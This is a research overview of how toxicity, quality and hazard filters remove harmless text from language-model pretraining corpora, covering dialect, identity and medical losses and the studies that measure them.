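# Compensating for what safety filters remove from the training data of language models

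## How safety filters work and why they remove harmless text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from the public web, with books, scientific papers and computer code added. Developers use programs called filters to remove abuse and pornography, garbled or badly written pages and, more recently, technical material that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The filters also remove text that developers did not mean to remove, such as writing in dialect, pages about minorities, medical articles and guides to securing a network. Researchers have begun to measure that loss and to look for ways to compensate for it without bringing back the hazard.

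Training corpora are too large for people to read. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Beam, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. The finished corpus held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

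### The path of a document

Filters serve three purposes. Toxicity filters remove abusive, hateful, obscene or sexual text. Quality filters keep text that resembles a chosen standard of good writing and drop the rest. Hazard filters remove dangerous technical knowledge. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and sorts the filtering methods they describe into eight kinds, including lists of banned web addresses and reliance on trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Most of the filters relevant to this report use a word list, a trained classifier, or a word list followed by a classifier.

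*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard filter with both parts in enough detail to trace one document through it. The filter was meant to remove biological knowledge that would help someone make bioweapons. To build its blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, then dropped the terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include the names of obscure virus strains, but also "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

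A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the corpus, as about 92% of the web documents did. A document with two or more goes to the classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and scores each chunk from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like the target. If any chunk scores above a threshold chosen by the developer, the filter removes the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document that looked about 99% harmless on the classifier's scale.

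Quality filters, by contrast, keep text that resembles text judged to be good. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of GPT-3 trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended by Reddit users, then discarded pages that differed too much from these. For Beam, Reflection AI had a language model grade several hundred thousand documents and trained a smaller classifier on the grades. Simple rules, followed by this classifier, cut the English web text from 47 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Resemblance is a crude test for unusual kinds of text. When Reflection AI tried a widely used set of rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each field. It had avoided this loss by first sorting the pages by subject and then filtering each subject separately.

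Filters usually make wrong decisions because they miss context. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, point out that a blocklist deletes a scholarly page that quotes a slur but keeps a hateful page that avoids the listed words. A classifier does better because it uses the surrounding text, so it can distinguish "virus" in a paper on influenza from "virus" in a manual on computer security. But it generalises from its training examples, so a page unlike any of them can get almost any score.

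### Rare targets and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of targets in the corpus that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed text that was a target. A filter can have high recall but very low precision, and usually does when the target is rare.

In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 1 in 200 is hazardous, so 5,000 documents are hazardous and 995,000 are harmless. A filter that catches 98% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would remove 4,900 hazardous documents and 19,900 harmless ones. About four out of five removed documents would be harmless, even though the filter classified 98% of all documents correctly. If the developer lowered the threshold to catch more of the 100 hazardous documents that got through, the filter might catch 99.5% of the hazardous documents but wrongly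 flag 8% of the harmless ones. It would then remove 75 more hazardous documents and 59,700 more harmless ones.

| Invented example | First threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 4,900 | 4,975 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 100 | 25 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,900 | 79,600 |
| Recall | 98% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 19.8% | 5.9% |

Catching each extra hazardous document means removing about 800 more harmless ones. In general, if *p* is the share of hazardous documents, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is half a per cent, *f* has to fall to about half a per cent before even half of the removed documents are hazardous.

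A filter's false alarms are concentrated in subjects close to its target. Suppose that 30,000 of the million documents are ordinary microbiology and medicine, and that three quarters of the false alarms at the first threshold are among them. The filter then removes only 2% of the harmless text overall, but it removes half of these documents and almost nothing about cookery or football.

Real filters can also remove mostly harmless text. Ngo and colleagues scored web pages by how readily a language model would continue them with a hateful sentence, and eleven people at their company then labelled a sample by hand. Of the documents flagged for removal, 9.43% were harmful, 83.16% were harmless, and 5.86% explained hateful views or argued against them. The method still had some ability to identify harmful text, since harmful documents were about fourteen times as common among those it flagged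 as among those it kept.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set that included web pages. More than a third of that test set was text the filter was meant to catch. The share in a web corpus is probably far lower, so 44% probably overstates the blocklist's precision in use. In annealing, the late and shorter stage of pretraining on selected high-quality and specialist text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist followed by the classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged, even though its threshold for flagging a document was extremely low.

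### Why developers accept the false alarms

OpenAI's *DALL-E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes filtering the training images for an image generator, gives the standard reason for a low threshold. OpenAI preferred losing good data to letting bad data in, because teaching a model new things later is much easier than making it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the images, many of them harmless, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*.

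There is good evidence that removing a subject from a finished model is hard. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review the methods that attempt this, known as unlearning, and report that a few steps of further training on the subject defeat the current ones. Anyone can do this training on an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore ranks filtering among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned.

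Missed documents can also do harm out of proportion to their number. Rathi and Radford recall that the early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray French sentences in English pages. When they deliberately corrupted some of their filter's labels, a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They also found that large models can relearn a harmless subject from the portion of it that survives filtering, which partly offsets the harm of over-removal. Even so, the most aggressive filters made their models worse in every area.

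The other half of OpenAI's argument is that a developer can teach a missing subject later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model of about one billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens, leaving out the most medical documents. Training it afterwards on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or one token for every 200,000 in pretraining, was enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This takes little computation, whether it is done by the developer or by an attacker who has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that recovery was far slower. Their filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. A likely explanation is that they tested whether the model could answer factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted text, and a model may learn the style of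 a medical paper well before the facts. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differ in subject and model size.

OpenAI's argument that a subject can be added back later justifies removing too much only if somebody does add it back.

### Three kinds of loss

The simplest loss is mistaken removal, where a filter removes text that never contained what it was meant to catch, such as a history of vaccination that names two viruses. Restoring such text would add no hazard, so in principle developers can do it safely. Finding it is difficult, because it requires judging millions of pages more accurately than the original filter did. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classification as a tractable engineering problem, and for mistaken removals they are probably right.

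Better classification does not help with dual-use text, which serves both legitimate and dangerous purposes. Someone repairing a software flaw, for example, needs to know how an intruder could exploit it. A filter that removes text explaining this has made no error, and putting the text back restores both uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, raise the same doubt about general scientific knowledge.

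Whether a removed page counts as a mistake or as dual-use text depends partly on the developer's policy. A page on the genetics of influenza is a false alarm if the developer wants to exclude only instructions for making weapons, but it is dual-use text if the developer wants to exclude everything that would help someone make them. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle this boundary. They based their definition of what to filter on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapons maker.

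A third loss occurs even when the removed text has no legitimate use. Models learn what racist abuse looks like from examples of it, and Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an earlier experiment in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at identifying toxicity.

### The paired-model test

To measure these losses, researchers first choose two abilities. The target ability is the one the filter should prevent, and the neighbouring ability is a closely related harmless one that the filter should leave intact but is most likely to damage. For Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, the target was knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the closest neighbour was ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in target and biology as its neighbour, because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous ability worth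 measuring. Glarou and Jaggi used the same pair.

The researchers then train two models from scratch in the same way, one on the unfiltered corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and compare them on both abilities. The two corpora must be the same size, or the comparison would mix the effect of losing certain text with the effect of having less text. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, while O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on some of their text twice. Both methods replace the removed text, which slightly compensates for losing it, so the test may understate the loss for a developer who has no spare text to add.

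Chen and colleagues report the share of above-chance performance that remains after filtering. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% on the weapons questions and the filtered model 30.8%, so the filtered model kept 5.8 of the 8.7 points above chance, or about two thirds. For the neighbouring ability, the ideal share is 1, and they found no significant drop at this threshold. Repeating the test at other thresholds shows how much of the neighbouring ability is lost with each further reduction in weapons performance.

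Measuring precision and recall on labelled examples cannot replace the expensive work of training two models. Chen and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Yet when they added it as a second check after a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that their labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

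The test finds losses only in abilities that somebody has thought to measure. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. If no benchmark covers a dialect or a small profession, a filter can damage the model's knowledge of it without the paired scores showing the loss.

### Common practice, few figures

Large developers now routinely filter their training data, but most publish little about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey that the reports on ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harm, and that later reports tended to be vaguer than earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers who had publicly mentioned removing harmful content. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

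The Beam report, from November 2026, gives the percentage of text lost at each stage of quality filtering for four kinds of web page, but it covers safety filtering in a single paragraph with no figures. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similarly unsuitable content, and personal information, and it leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. Readers can't tell from this how much writing on sexual health, for example, the filters removed along with the pornography. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* criticizes such omissions because they make it hard to compare filters.

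*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-relevant content and child sexual abuse material among its priorities. With a shared filter, each developer would not have to build its own, and outsiders might find one filter easier to audit than a dozen private ones. However, every developer that used it would also remove the same harmless text by mistake.

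## What toxicity and quality filters remove

One word list has already spread from developer to developer in this way. The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" was first used to keep crude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Google researchers then used it to build C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of English web text, and trained their model T5 on that corpus. Several later corpora include C4, so they have the same gaps.

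### The banned words of C4

C4 comes from a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its developers deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist, even once. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as racist and homophobic slurs. A false match removed a whole document from C4, whereas in a search box it would remove only one suggestion.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues published C4 with and without this step and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the average deleted page was more than three times as long as the average surviving one. This is to be expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, since long pages contain more words.

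Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Most of the deleted text therefore doesn't seem to have been pornography, though the list's precision may have been higher than 31% because some pages in the other clusters were probably abusive.

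They also checked which identity terms appeared in deleted pages more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most overrepresented, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. When they read a sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample did contain the offensive or sexual material that the developers wanted to remove. With so few documents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more.

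The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in AAE.

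### African American English in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same dialect model to 12 open corpora. The share of documents in AAE ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its successor, RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. They also examined FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, and found a share of 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

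Their counts for C4 roughly confirm the earlier audit. They found 447,032 AAE documents in the version made without the word list and 280,604 in the version made with it, 37% fewer. But restoring all the removed AAE documents would raise AAE's share of C4 only from 0.07% to 0.11%. Most of the shortage arises earlier, from what the crawler collects and from other cleaning steps. Deas and colleagues also suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. If so, restoring filtered documents can correct only a small part of AAE's underrepresentation, and a developer who wants more AAE has to find it elsewhere.

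The true amount of AAE is probably even smaller than these counts. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the dialect model had rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought that about half of the C4 documents that did contain features of AAE were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that half did not look human-written, and the rest included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect.

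The readers also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 not filtered with the word list, so the list had removed some text of this kind. However, the readers hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes. The 28.9% figure is therefore a rough average of conflicting opinions and would be a weak basis for deciding which documents to put back. A model may also need to understand text that it should not produce. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

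Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them, including language, toxicity and quality filters, were more likely to remove the AAE pages. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that use Wikipedia as their standard of good text. The result needs some caution, because the researchers used only AAE pages that the dialect model had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and in C4 the readers found the least genuine dialect in that range. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how filters score pages full of rappers' names.

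A second test avoided this problem by using collections of known origin: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. Transcripts of everyday speech are rare online, so a web crawler mostly finds the kinds of AAE that filters are most likely to remove.

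Filtering can also change which features of a dialect remain. Before the word list was applied, the most common AAE feature in the C4 documents was leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", but it was far less common afterwards. Speakers differ in how much they use such features, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the loss may affect some groups more, such as Southern or working-class speakers.

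### Who gets written about

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how filters affect mentions of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, found the named people who have entries in Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and sorted them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters on the samples and counted the mentions removed.

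| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
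| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five toxicity filters reduced mentions of a group of women more than mentions of any other group. OpenAI found that its filter for DALL-E 2 also removed more pictures of women than of men. Part of the gap in text comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not one of the five most common in the unfiltered samples.

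The effect on the gender balance of the corpus was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by the figures in the table, 21.2% after the C4 word list was applied. The quality filters removed more mentions of men, and the one trained on pages linked from Reddit would raise the share of women to 24.7%. As with AAE, most of the imbalance existed before filtering.

The filters also differ in which sentences they flag as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, a collection of terms associated with hate speech, included "married to" and "of white". A developer who picks one of these tools also decides, perhaps unknowingly, which harmless sentences to remove.

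Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. The quality filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of the text but kept about 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged. The stricter quality filter removed 45% of the text and kept 69% of those sentences. Both kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers identity words as well as named people. It ran four filters on Common Crawl and analysed the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. The C4 word list accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It accounted for 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. Sexual vocabulary is therefore more often the trigger when writing about transgender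 people is removed than when writing about cisgender people is. The figures don't show how often filters remove writing about transgender people in general, because they cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged.

In the audit's most extreme result, the same word list flagged 99% of the sentences in this set that mentioned Central America, while a classifier used to build the Dolma corpus flagged 8%. A few very similar pages could produce a result like this, so it is weak evidence of a general bias against Central Americans.

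Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. They would keep, for example, a clinical description of scraping a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong in ordinary use. But the C4 audit also found that much of the deleted text was harmless.

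### What counts as good writing

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters do. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus, retains 2.1% of its original pool after filtering and deduplication. Because so little text remains, the definition of quality largely determines whose writing a model learns from.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. The filter estimates the probability that a text is high quality from its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. These articles make it possible to compare areas because the writers are similar in age and write in the same genre, and census data describe the area each school serves.

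Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the factors in the analysis explained about 14% of the variation between schools. However, public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

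Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. This suggests how a filter with no information about wealth can still have a social bias. Students in different places may write about different things, and some write more personally, which affects their scores.

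Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other measures of quality, and its scores did not track accuracy or literary merit. Reliable and unreliable news sites received indistinguishable scores. On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

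*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters for quality or for English on 10.3 million websites with a page describing the owner. It used these pages to identify each owner's occupation, location and interests. One of the quality filters again imitated GPT-3's. When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, this filter deleted a third of the pages by home inspectors and about a quarter of those by estate agents. When set to keep only the highest-scoring tenth, it kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Across the quality classifiers, pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

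Contrary to their expectations, nearly every filter was more likely to remove pages by organisations than pages by individuals, even though organisations can pay for editing. There was also no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. The clearest geographical gap came from the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages did mix languages, but others were in English and the filter misidentified them because they contained unfamiliar names of people, places and products.

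These removals are mistakes, because nobody wanted to exclude home inspectors or English speakers in Asia. The usual objection to restoring their pages, that weak text wastes computation, may matter less as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually overtook models trained on filtered versions, and that larger models reached this point sooner. If that holds for the largest models, developers could avoid much of the loss from quality filters by filtering less.

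### Why toxicity classifiers misjudge harmless text

A toxicity classifier learns whatever distinguishes the abusive examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that much online abuse is directed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the abusive examples. The classifier can then treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

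Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, and the word "gay" appears in 6% of the abusive comments and 1% of the harmless ones. Then 40% of the comments containing the word are abusive, four times the overall rate, even though most of them are harmless. A classifier that relies on the word will give a higher toxicity score to every page that contains it, including a page about marriage law. If the developer has set a low threshold for removal, the word alone may be enough to remove the page.

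Classifiers misjudge dialect for a different reason than they misjudge identity words. According to Xu and colleagues, the people who label the examples are often unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) and mistake it for abuse, and the classifier then reproduces their mistakes. Better labelling would directly help with dialect, but a classifier could still learn to treat identity words as signs of abuse even if every label were correct.

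Developers also use these classifiers on text unlike their training examples. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) makes this point about Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on comments from online discussions. The paper discusses text written by language models, but the same mismatch arises when a developer runs Perspective on medical articles or court reports.

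Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge because their meaning depends on who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues note that listeners find one reclaimed racial slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. The C4 list bans that slur outright. Even a classifier rarely has information about the author, and a single sentence may not contain enough to tell how the slur is meant. A page-level filter that included the author's description of themselves might do better, but it would raise privacy concerns.

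Researchers have poor measurements of how much reclaimed language filters remove. Stranisci and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Dorn and colleagues found that detectors of harmful speech did worst on texts written by the communities they were supposed to protect, and Draetta and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs in Italian. Researchers can use such studies to identify classifier mistakes on these words, but not to count the reclaimed uses a filter deletes from a web corpus. None of the corpus audits above separates reclaimed uses from hostile ones.

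*SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, comes closest to linking the filtering of this kind of language to a trained model's performance. For each term, it compares how the filters used for Dolma scored sentences containing the term with how well a model of about one billion parameters, trained on Dolma, predicted those sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant relation to the model's predictions. Quality scores did, and the model predicted slang worse in sentences with low scores. The paper suggests that quality filters may be why queer slang is poorly represented. That is plausible, but informal sentences may be harder for any model to predict, whatever the filters removed. Only a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered text could separate the two explanations.

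### What the models lost

To test toxicity filtering, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained others on versions of C4 without the pages that had high Perspective scores. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second filter.

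The filtering reduced toxicity. When the researchers gave each model the start of a toxic text and sampled 25 continuations, the chance that Perspective would rate at least one as toxic fell from 87% for the ordinary model to 41% for the most heavily filtered one. Human raters also found its output less toxic and saw little difference in grammar or comprehensibility.

Filtering raised the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The strictest filter raised it by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones, making the model about as good overall as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of the increase may come from less varied training text, though Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the models had overfitted, that is, memorised their smaller training sets and become worse at predicting new text.

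Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for it worsened the most. The model was already worse at predicting AAE tweets than white-aligned ones, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. These results are direct evidence that a toxicity classifier's biases can pass into a model through its training data.

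Xu and colleagues, whom readers often cite for the same conclusion, tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic after it had already been trained. They did not filter a pretraining corpus. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its word choice during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. None of these methods removes text that the model has already learned from, although further training can make the model forget.

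They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The same method raised perplexity on AAE from 193 to 425, a factor of 2.2, so the proportional increase was only slightly larger than for white-aligned English. The gap became very large only when they increased the strength of the other steering method, until perplexity on AAE was almost 400 times that on white-aligned text. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also found that quality fell further when the prompt was in AAE.

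Measures like these can also miss bias. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit for the method that generates several continuations and discards the toxic ones. If the method always accepts at least a share *ε* of continuations, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than −ln(*ε*)/*n* for a text of *n* tokens. With a share of 1% and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.05. A system could therefore reject nearly everything it generated about women, and its loss would barely change. The formula does not apply to filtered training data, but Welbl and colleagues warn that the same concern does. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

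Both experiments used small English models from before the era of chatbots, and current developers train on far more text, with different filters. Larger corpora might soften the effect, since even a tiny share of several trillion tokens is a lot of AAE, but stricter quality filters might make it worse. The recent studies do not settle this. *Data Caricatures* and the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues examine corpora and filters without training models, and *SLAyiNG* examines a model without comparing it to an unfiltered version. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which trains German models on heavily filtered text, leaves tests for demographic bias to future work. Researchers have trained matched pairs of newer models, with and without filtering, to study the removal of dangerous knowledge. Testing those pairs on AAE and on text about minorities would be the easiest way to update the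 2021 results.

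## What hazard filters remove, and what it costs the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained the best documented of these pairs, using 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the text that their biology filter removes. They also published samples of the removed documents. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on weapons knowledge, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a similar comparison for hacking in October 2026.

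### How much a biology filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages: a blocklist flags text, and a classifier then checks what was flagged. The classifier is an adapted version of ModernBERT, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it.

Many of the blocklist's 6,178 terms name everyday laboratory supplies. A random sample of 100 terms includes Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme for copying DNA, and Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium, a liquid for growing cells. Two terms are enough for the blocklist to flag a paper, so it would flag a breast cancer study that mentions both. Such terms were likely to end up on the list because O'Brien and colleagues kept a term if papers on the target subject accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology.

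The blocklist's 98% recall and 44% precision come from the harder of two test sets, and neither figure carries over to the web. Hazardous documents made up a larger share of the test set than they do of the web, and the content was also different. Three quarters of the set's 30,330 documents were scientific papers and other specialist texts, or versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The other 7,664 were real web pages, but they all came from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so recall on them was bound to be 100%. Nobody knows how many hazardous web pages escape the blocklist by describing the subject in everyday words.

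The flagged web pages give a better idea of precision. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, label 74,865 of them, and it classed 8,538 (11%) as targets. The true share may be lower, because the model was told to count borderline pages as targets and to lean towards counting technical writing about COVID as well.

The share of documents removed depends heavily on whether the classifier gets to overrule the blocklist, and on its threshold for removal.

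| Filter | Removed from 409.9 million pretraining documents | Removed from 89.1 million annealing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 34.5 million (8.42%) | 8.3 million (9.36%) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.4 million (4.96%) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 3.9 million (0.94%) | 1.8 million (2.02%) |

If the 11% figure holds for the whole pretraining corpus, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist removed were targets and 30.6 million were harmless. The two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed about as many documents as there were targets, which suggests that a better filter could have kept most of the harmless documents. However, the close match is less impressive because the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels, and the two sets of 3.9 million may not overlap completely. O'Brien and colleagues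 released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear how much protection this filter gives.

Both filtered models in the main results were trained without any of the 34.5 million documents. Even the milder of the two filters used the blocklist alone on the pretraining corpus and applied the classifier only during annealing.

O'Brien and colleagues made this choice because they wanted a simple filter and preferred to remove too much, not because computation was limited. Building the two-stage filter and running it on both corpora would take only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A developer could easily add a third, more careful stage for the documents that the first two flag, and O'Brien and colleagues mention extra stages as a way to raise precision.

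### What was in the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues printed 12 documents that the two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data at the 0.0105 threshold, two chosen at random from each of six sources. The scientific papers were a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. The web pages were a report on transplant rejection in mice and a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID. One Wikipedia article was about combining antibiotics, and the other was about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short in March 2020.

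Two documents came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. One was about gene sequencing, and the other was about how to stop people from reverse-engineering software written for Microsoft's .NET platform. The last four came from collections of exercises and answers. One exercise was to translate a few sentences into French, including one about drought monitoring, and another was to summarise a news article on deadly viruses. The other two documents were answers, one about prostate cancer and one about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria.

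None of the 12 explains how to make or spread a biological weapon. Whether the filter was wrong to remove all of them depends on how broadly the developer defines the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues count Wikipedia articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the likely targets, and by that standard the filter was right to remove the two documents on antibiotics. The amoxicillin answer mentions how bacteria resist the drug, but so does any microbiology textbook. No sensible definition of the hazard covers the oil story, the tournament or the .NET question, and it is unclear which two blocklist terms the .NET question could have contained.

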